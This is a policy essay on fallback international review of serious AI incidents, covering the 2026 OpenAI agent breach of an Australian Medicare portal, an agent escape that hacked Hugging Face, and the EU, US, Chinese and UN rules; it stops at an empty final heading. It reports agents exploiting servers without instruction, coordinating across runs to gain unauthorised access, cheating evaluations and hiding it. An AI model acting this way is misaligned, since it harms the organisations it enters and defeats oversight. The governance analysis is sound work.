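# Could an international body review AI developers' serious incidents when national authorities fail to?

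## Serious AI incidents and the idea of fallback review

In fallback review, which lawyers also call subsidiary review, an international body takes up a case only after national authorities have done nothing or handled it badly. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, works roughly this way, as do the human rights courts that hear complaints against states. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI. It would review serious incidents at frontier AI developers, meaning the companies and public bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

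The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents run by American companies broke into other organisations' computer systems, including government systems abroad. (An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works through a many-step task without a person directing each step.) One of the best-documented cases involved Australia.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. It was already early morning on 19 June in Australia, so both dates appear in accounts of what followed. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline by the journalist Tom Williams based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

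The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about four and five in the morning, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia. The site publishes aggregate figures from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Three months later in New York, Prime Minister of Australia Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had then run into repeated blocks and tried other routes until one worked.

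OpenAI gave a more technical description in its later email to the agency. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of the internal program files and settings, list files, and write a small test file to the server and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

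Nobody at OpenAI or in Canberra seems to have noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective search of what the company described as billions of agent training and evaluation runs. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, starts its account of the discovery with a different incident, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

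OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, using an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon in a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September. The same day, the agency notified the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute were not told until the weekend, nine days after the email.

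Even then, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Her remarks appear in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story that misdates the breach to July. Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

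On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's part of the delay to a parliamentary committee. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the organisations concerned, and had since learned that it should tell them early, even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Australia learned of the intrusion into its own server because the company that ran the agent chose to report it.

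Once the news reached the top of government, the response was quick. Albanese announced a taskforce under his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), together with the cyber security coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. In PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released the same day, the department set out what the review should cover:

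- reporting requirements for AI-related cyber incidents
- how agencies share information and escalate
- what AI firms owe the government during an incident
- whether existing offences and penalties deter anyone
- how to harden government networks

The government also referred the incident to parliament's joint committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should pursue. OpenAI promised its own Australian task force, which The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) described as a measure to prevent future attacks.

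PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the result of the official inquiry, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, but its conduct since then constructive. It also criticised the government, whose incident procedures were designed for malicious hacking and gave staff no good way to recognise something this unfamiliar, so the wider policy questions got no early attention. Australia had backed its 18 recommendations by 11 November, as Ofonagoro reported in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). The review was candid for a government examining itself, especially since Services Australia, where the warning had sat in an inbox for a day and a half, took part in it.

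### Home states and affected states

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm or a grave loss of control. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident, but somebody stopped it or it happened to cause little harm. The exact definitions vary between statutes.

The Medicare breach is hard to classify. It was a near miss in terms of harm, since Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public anyway. The loss of control looks worse, because an agent given an innocuous research task ran its own instructions on a government server without being told to, and its developer took weeks to find out. Marles himself complained about the loss of control, comparing the portal's protection to a fence, not a very high one, that the agent had climbed without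 anyone asking it to.

The United States and Australia both had a stake in what happened next. The United States is OpenAI's home state, meaning the country where a developer is based and which has legal power over it. Australia was an affected state, meaning one where the harm or intrusion happens. A country can be both. Within two days of Albanese's announcement, it emerged that AI agents had also hacked US government websites. The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026) linked this to Albanese's campaign for global standards. If American developers ran those agents, the United States was both the home state and an affected state, and had every reason to use its powers.

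When an incident harms one country and the developer is based in another, the harmed country may have a motive to investigate but lack the power to do so. Australia had a strong motive because the server was its own and its ministers had to answer for the incident in public. But the people who launched the agent work for OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco, and the record of what the agent did is in OpenAI's systems. Australia can apply its own computer-crime law to an intrusion on its territory, and it can use OpenAI's wish to do business there as leverage. If OpenAI had refused to hand over its logs, though, Australian investigators would probably have had to ask the American authorities for help and wait for it.

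American courts could order OpenAI to produce the same logs far more easily, but officials in Washington might not want them to. The damage was slight and occurred abroad, and a government that regards its AI companies as a national asset has little to gain from embarrassing one of them over an incident involving a foreign statistics website.

PM&C's reviewers seem to have had this imbalance in mind. They observed that developers can see their models' behaviour and emerging risks better than anyone else. They also recommended that Australia keep encouraging frontier AI firms to set up research, training and safety work in the country, to "maximise leverage" over them. In effect, Australia would try to become a little more of a home state. It can attempt this because it is rich and has a sizeable market, but most of the countries whose systems an agent might enter cannot.

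The Medicare breach is a weak example of national failure, because Australia got what it needed without an international body. OpenAI disclosed the breach, briefed officials, sent an executive to testify and apologised. A spokesperson quoted in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) said the company was supplying technical information to support the investigations. Australia was responsible for the nine days it took for news of the email to reach the prime minister's office, and an international reviewer would not have made Services Australia read its mail faster. The breach better illustrates Australia's dependence on the developer, since each useful step relied on OpenAI's willingness to take it. A company facing heavier liability, or one whose agent had done real damage, might have been less forthcoming.

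The scale of the problem is a stronger reason to look beyond national investigations. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving agents that acted against their users' intentions. To find these incidents, it was searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. No affected government could easily repeat that search, even if it had the data. Each government sees only the incident on its own network, so only the company, and its home state if it asks, can tell whether a hundred small incidents have a common cause.

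### Who acts first

International law already has several ways of giving priority to national authorities, and people often confuse them with one another. They differ in what they regulate and in who has to prove what.

*Subsidiarity* is the principle that a higher authority acts only where a lower one cannot do the job well enough. Its best-known legal form is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which applies in fields where the EU shares power with its member states. In those fields, the EU may act only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

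The International Criminal Court follows a rule called *complementarity*. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, the court must leave a case to any state with jurisdiction that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The judges decide whether this exception applies case by case, based on what the state has actually done.

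Under the rule of *exhaustion of local remedies*, a person who wants to bring a claim against a state before an international body must first take it through that state's own courts or procedures, so that the state has a chance to put things right. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, rejects applications from people who skipped an effective remedy at home.

The three principles apply differently to the Medicare breach. Subsidiarity bears on whether states should create an international reviewer at all, and the hundred notifications would be relevant evidence because they suggest a problem too large for governments to handle separately. Complementarity would apply only once such a body existed, and would depend on whether Australia or the United States was genuinely investigating this breach. Exhaustion might hardly matter, because in disputes between states the rule covers claims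 that a government brings on behalf of an injured citizen or company, and Australia would be complaining about its own server. If the server had belonged to an Australian hospital group, the government might well have to wait to bring a claim until the group had tried the American courts.

All three differ from bodies that can act without waiting for national authorities to fail. The UN Security Council created the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and gave it primacy over national courts, so it could ask them to hand over a case at any stage. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely visit nuclear sites without anyone first having to show that the national regulator has failed. An AI body on that model might have received OpenAI's report in August, at the same time as Australia or before it.

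An international body that reviewed AI incidents first, without waiting for national authorities, could act faster and would not have to accuse a government of failure before starting. But states would have to let outsiders into their most valuable companies in every case, not only when national authorities had failed, and the body would need a large permanent staff with skills that AI developers are also competing to hire. Fallback review would require less of states, which is the main reason to think that they might accept it. However, a reviewer who must wait for a national process to fail starts months after the incident and depends on somebody having kept the evidence. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August because it had stored the runs.

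### What a fallback system has to settle

The designers of such a system would first have to decide which incidents it covers. A threshold based on harm would exclude the Medicare breach, while one based on loss of control might include it along with many of the hundred others, which would be too many for a small body to review.

National failure is also hard to define when the home state and the affected state are different. Suppose that Australia investigates diligently but cannot get the logs, and that the United States, which could get them, does nothing. If the test is whether any state is genuinely dealing with the incident, Australia's efforts would keep the international body out and the investigation would stay stuck. The body could step in if the test is instead whether the state with power over the evidence is dealing with the incident. The International Criminal Court's rule,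 copied word for word, leans towards the first test, although a state's inability to obtain evidence can count in favour of the court taking a case. Slowness is similarly hard to judge, because a government may delay in bad faith or for a mundane reason, as Services Australia did by checking a mailbox once a day.

The reviewer's powers matter as much as its timing. It might only be able to request documents, or it could have the power to demand them, question staff and inspect systems. Without the company's records, the reviewer would know less than Australia did on 21 September, the day before the technical briefing.

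It is also unclear whom those powers would bind. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, human rights courts hear cases against states, and neither has jurisdiction over a company as such. Yet a company owned the logs and the model, and decided to wait 29 days before sending an email. A reviewer with authority only over governments would have to go through the home state, whose inaction prompted the review.

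Finally, a review could result in a public account of what happened, recommendations, compensation for the affected state, or a penalty. Governments will be warier of the body the further along this range it can go. PM&C addressed its recommendations to the Australian government, and none of them binds OpenAI.

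## What national authorities can and must do after an incident

A fallback reviewer would have to judge how national authorities had handled an incident, and would naturally start with what their own law required of them. In late 2026, that law mostly requires companies to submit a report, and rarely requires officials to do much more than read it. The European Union imposes the most complete duties, but none of the companies behind the 2026 incidents is based there.

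### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has one reporting duty for models and another for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must report serious incidents, and possible ways of fixing them, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The only deadline is "without undue delay".

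Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. The deadline is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if somebody died, and 15 days otherwise.

Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident, which requires that an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition covers only harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. A case where an agent breaks into a server but does little damage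 doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, fills part of this gap. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. The version in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for a first report and adds cyberattacks to the list of triggers:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
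- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to look for incidents can also be slow to report them. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and the Code would not have required anyone to forward it to Canberra.

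In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission expected Article 73 to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will cover almost nothing until those dates, because the postponed rules include the ones that define a high-risk system.

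Even after 2027, the duty for high-risk systems may not cover many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. For now, the duty that matters to a frontier AI developer is the one in Article 55, which has a vague deadline.

### The AI Office

The AI Office gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It alone now enforces the Act against most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand documents, order a company to preserve data, question staff, and enter and seal business premises in the Union. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever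 is higher. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an investigation. Under a separate part of the Act, which covers the models themselves, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model and impose fines up to the same maximum.

The office may choose not to use these powers. It "may" open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act, and an Article 55 report does not by itself oblige it to do anything. Under Article 73, the authority that receives a report must take "appropriate measures" within seven days, which could mean restricting or withdrawing a product, but the provider is responsible for investigating the incident. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The office then has four months to say whether it will act and,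 if not, why.

An investigation by the office also has a narrower purpose than an accident inquiry. Its officials look for violations of the AI Act, but a company can lose control of an agent in a way that others could learn from without violating the Act.

The first cases suggest that the AI Office takes incidents seriously but depends heavily on what companies volunteer. In September 2026, a spokesperson said the Commission was investigating a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*,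 which broke that story, noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, linked the requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

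Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases at all. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may escape the duty. One likely reason is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a closed test onto the open internet could plausibly be either exempt or covered.

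The EU's AI Office is better described as a supranational regulator than as the international reviewer proposed here, although it stands above national governments and can question companies. EU members have given it part of their own power, and it uses that power on companies directly, without waiting for a member state to fail. For the systems under its sole responsibility, national regulators have no enforcement role to fail in. The office also isn't responsible for judging how well a government handled an incident.

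The AI Office has much the same power over an American developer as the authorities of a large affected state. It can threaten a fine that any company with European customers would take seriously, but its inspectors can enter only premises in the Union. If the logs are in California, the office can order the company to produce them and penalise a refusal, but it cannot collect them itself. Under a worldwide system of fallback review, the AI Office would therefore be one of the authorities that act first, and an international body might have to judge whether the office's response was adequate.

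### California, New York and Washington

The companies involved in the Medicare, Hugging Face and German website incidents are based in the United States, where the main incident-reporting laws for frontier developers come from individual states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

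The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
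- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item makes SB 53 broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone. SB 53 is narrower in most other respects. An agent that enters a foreign government's server, reads some program files and leaves would probably meet none of the four conditions.

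New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now resembles the Californian law. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or US$1 billion in damage, but the final text adopts California's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

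| Duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system, to the authorities where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set nationally; as for Article 55 where the AI Office enforces | Take "appropriate measures" within seven days |
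| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | US$1 million per violation, for large developers | Review the report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeat violations | Publish an annual report |

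The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with US$20 billion in annual revenue that failed to report one incident could be fined US$600 million in the EU and US$1 million in California.

The federal government has concentrated on testing and standards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give a federal testing body access to their models before and after release. That body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. White House memoranda set out the responsibilities of federal agencies that use AI. These arrangements might help officials understand an incident, but the agreements are voluntary, and neither the standards initiative nor the memoranda require a developer to report one.

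Federal prosecutors could investigate an intrusion as a computer crime. However, the main American hacking statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, so it is hard to apply when nobody told the agent to break in. Prosecutors also choose their cases, and no foreign government can compel them to take one.

### China, the United Kingdom and Australia

China, the other main home of frontier developers, has separate rules for generative AI services, labelling, human-like chatbots and, since May 2026, agents. The 2023 generative AI measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty concerns content, so an agent's intrusion into a server would not obviously trigger it.

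China's general cybersecurity rules come closer. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report larger incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure, and to send a summary of causes and lessons within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These deadlines are much shorter than the European or American ones. But the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network in China. If a Chinese company's agent broke into a server in Brazil, the rules would not clearly require the company to tell anyone.

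The UK AI Security Institute is a well-regarded technical body, but it has no enforcement powers. In July 2026, it disclosed 19 events in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its own capability tests. Britain's binding rules on general-purpose AI are in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and neither imposes a duty on the company that builds a model. The only British reporting provision in operation is a non-binding request that firms have procedures for reporting incidents, not that they report any.

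Australia had a similar gap when the Medicare breach happened. Its binding provisions on general-purpose AI applied only to particular sectors, and the only reporting provision that covered AI providers was non-binding guidance. The government accepted its review's recommendations in November, which may lead to firmer duties but does not itself change the law.

### How rarely the rules are complete

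The British and Australian findings come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which studies places that have no frontier developer but are influential as markets or rule-makers, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the EU. For fallback review, these are a sample of likely affected states. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and AI models helped extract much of the material. The researchers recorded something as absent only after completing a set search, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

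For incident reporting, the researchers looked for a chain of four elements:

- an addressee, the body that receives the report
- a trigger, the harm that activates the duty
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report

In the sample, 27 provisions impose or recommend some form of reporting, but only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The third is a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts, which sets a 72-hour deadline. Nineteen provisions specify no consequence. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty of any kind: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

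Article 55 fails the test because "without undue delay" is not a fixed period. Schwab and colleagues reason that a company cannot breach a duty at any definite point if the duty has no fixed period. This is strict, because a regulator can still decide that a delay of several months was undue and impose a fine. The count is generous in another respect, because the two complete European provisions cover high-risk systems and so have little to apply to before December 2027. Article 55 is the only provision in the sample that binds a frontier developer today.

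India, Israel and South Korea route at least some AI reports through channels built for something else, such as cyber-incidents, financial crime or data breaches. This is quick and cheap because a regulator already oversees the firms. But companies may not have to report an AI incident, however alarming, if no personal data leaks, no service goes down and no suspicious payment occurs. No jurisdiction legally requires companies to report near misses. India recommends keeping its planned incident database free of penalties so that companies will come forward. That could produce more reports than a threat of fines, though nobody has yet tested it on a frontier developer.

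Each company reports on its own product to its own regulator. None of the rules the team found requires anyone to combine reports from different companies and look for a shared cause, or creates a body to examine whether OpenAI's hundred or so notifications are connected.

An assessment of 24 countries points the same way by a different route. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators of readiness for AI risks. The top two grades indicate "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for spotting and monitoring risks, but far fewer did for acting on them:

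| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of risk signals | About two-thirds |
| Incident response, recovery and post-incident review | About 40% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | About a quarter |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Under 30% |

A quarter of 24 countries is six. The figure for post-incident review is probably too high, because the indicator also covers emergency response and system recovery. A country with a good cyber-emergency team could score well without ever having examined the causes of an AI incident. The grades are also based on published documents, which are better evidence that an arrangement exists than that it works. Still, this assessment and the mapping both found incident reporting to be among the weakest parts of AI governance, despite using different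 samples and methods.

### Three missing duties

The most serious gap for a fallback system is that none of the AI laws described here requires anyone to notify a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered. SB 53 allows Californian officials to pass reports only to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Even inside the EU, notice may not reach the country where the harm occurred. When a provider reports on a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises, the office must promptly inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If an American developer with a legal representative in Dublin reported that such a system had failed in a Polish hospital, the amended Act would require the office to inform Irish officials but not Polish ones.

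An affected state that isn't notified of an incident may never open a national process, and a reviewer that waits for that process to fail could wait indefinitely. A fallback body therefore could not make much use of its power to review without a rule on notifying affected states.

The laws also leave investigation largely to the company. Under both Article 73 and the Code of Practice, the provider works out what went wrong and reports its conclusions. Californian officials must review the reports they receive, but SB 53 does not require them to check a developer's account against its logs. Australia's review of the Medicare breach went further than any of these laws would have required, and it happened because the prime minister ordered it. A government could therefore comply with its own incident law without independently investigating anything, so compliance is a poor measure of whether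 its process was adequate.

Authorities also have limited duties to publish what they learn about incidents. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations and on binding commitments, including the names of the companies and any penalties, but it has no duty to publish incident reports or explain what caused an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will instead issue an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. An affected government would therefore often have no official account to help it show that the home state had handled an incident badly, and it might not be able to establish whether anyone had investigated.

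## International bodies that exist and those proposed

As of December 2026, states have not given any international body the job of investigating AI incidents or judging how a government handled one. The United Nations has come closest, through a panel of scientists that published a study of one breach in September. The panel relied on material that others chose to disclose and had no power to demand the rest.

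### The breach of Hugging Face

The incident began while OpenAI was training and evaluating agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The company had restricted the agents' network access and intended each run to stay separate. But according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News report, the agents coordinated between runs through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose, and gained internet and administrator access that OpenAI had not authorised.

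About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period the UN panel later examined. Some cheated in their evaluations and tried to hide it. Others risked getting no reward so that the group would benefit, and called this a "sacrifice" in their messages.

The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, including a research cluster. In July, they also broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

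Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States was both the home state and the most obvious affected state. No foreign government depended on the US government for the facts. The case for an international reviewer is therefore weaker here than in most cross-border incidents, although Hugging Face has users worldwide.

### The UN panel's review

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, are the co-chairs. The panel writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter thematic briefs on new developments. It can inform policy but not prescribe it, and it does not cover military AI. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel described its mandate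 as "strictly scientific" and "non-political".

The panel chose the Hugging Face breach for its first brief, released on 21 September, roughly two months after the attack. The official summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, lists the three kinds of evidence the panel had: disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and wider research on how agents behave.

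This was better evidence than most incidents would produce. The victim was an AI company with its own records of the attack and the skill to interpret them, so the panel did not have to depend on OpenAI alone. A hospital or a statistics office could have given the panel much less evidence. METR's work was a further check, but it has no legal powers either, so it can see only what a company agrees to show it.

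The panel's main conclusion was that the breach combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives the "default interpretation" that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it warned that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones.

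The panel also observed that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a reason to pool reports internationally, but it does not show that anyone should review how governments handle them. Every government could handle its own incidents competently and still miss a cause common to incidents in several countries.

On what to do next, the panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and made no recommendations.

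The panel's independence is a strength. The UN provides a secretariat, but it does not direct the scientific work, and the findings do not need UN approval. This study could begin without any government's consent or any accusation against the United States.

But the panel's mandate gives it no power to question engineers, inspect a system or order a company to produce logs, and no government has to answer its questions. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had only Hugging Face's account and some general research. States are next due to discuss the panel's work at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, ten months after the attack.

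The panel therefore reviewed the breach without powers to investigate it. This was also not fallback review, because the panel did not ask, either before starting or in its findings, whether American authorities had dealt with the incident adequately. The press release and summary discuss the agents, their training and the safeguards around them, but do not assess any government's response.

Critics complained that the panel let the company off lightly too. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of secure design and oversight as a technical puzzle about the model. They object to sentences such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which blame the software agents and leave out the people who built and deployed them. They argue that corporate liability law already gives governments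 enough reason to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel had acknowledged liability as an option, but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.

The criticism is partly unfair, because the panel's finding that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked is a finding about OpenAI's conduct. The panel also noted that the agents' behaviour followed from deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. It did not establish who made those choices or why, perhaps partly because of the evidence it had. Transcripts of what agents wrote can reveal a good deal about the agents, but finding out whether managers ignored a warning or cut a security check to save time requires internal emails and interviews, which the panel could not compel.

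### The Security Council and the US-China channel

The UN Security Council is the only existing international body that could, in theory, do much more. The UN Charter allows it to investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and to impose binding measures if it finds a threat to peace. A serious enough AI incident could qualify. However, the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, can veto its resolutions. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but Council members have rarely followed that rule.

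On 23 September, France used its turn as president of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was a briefing, a format that does not normally end in a decision. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

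The speakers from science and industry wanted more done about incidents. Their requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were:

- a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism (Bengio)
- fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive)
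- notification of incidents that matter for global security, and systems that let states verify commitments (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive)
- measures such as mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did (Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive)

Delangue's proposal would have helped the UN panel most, because it would have given the panel the raw record instead of a company's description. The proposal came from the company that had been attacked. All four requests concern what companies or governments should share. Xinhua does not mention anyone at the meeting asking for a body to examine a government that had received a report and ignored it.

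Within three days of the meeting, China and the United States had both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the American statement calls them "SI incidents" after "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The two governments also agreed to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

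The channel could be useful in an emergency. If a Chinese AI agent were loose in an American power company's network, for example, each side might need to know quickly whether the other had acted deliberately. But the channel connects only the two home states. Other countries, such as Kenya or Australia, would have no right to use it, and neither the American nor the Chinese statement provides for anyone to examine an incident afterwards.

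### Four official proposals

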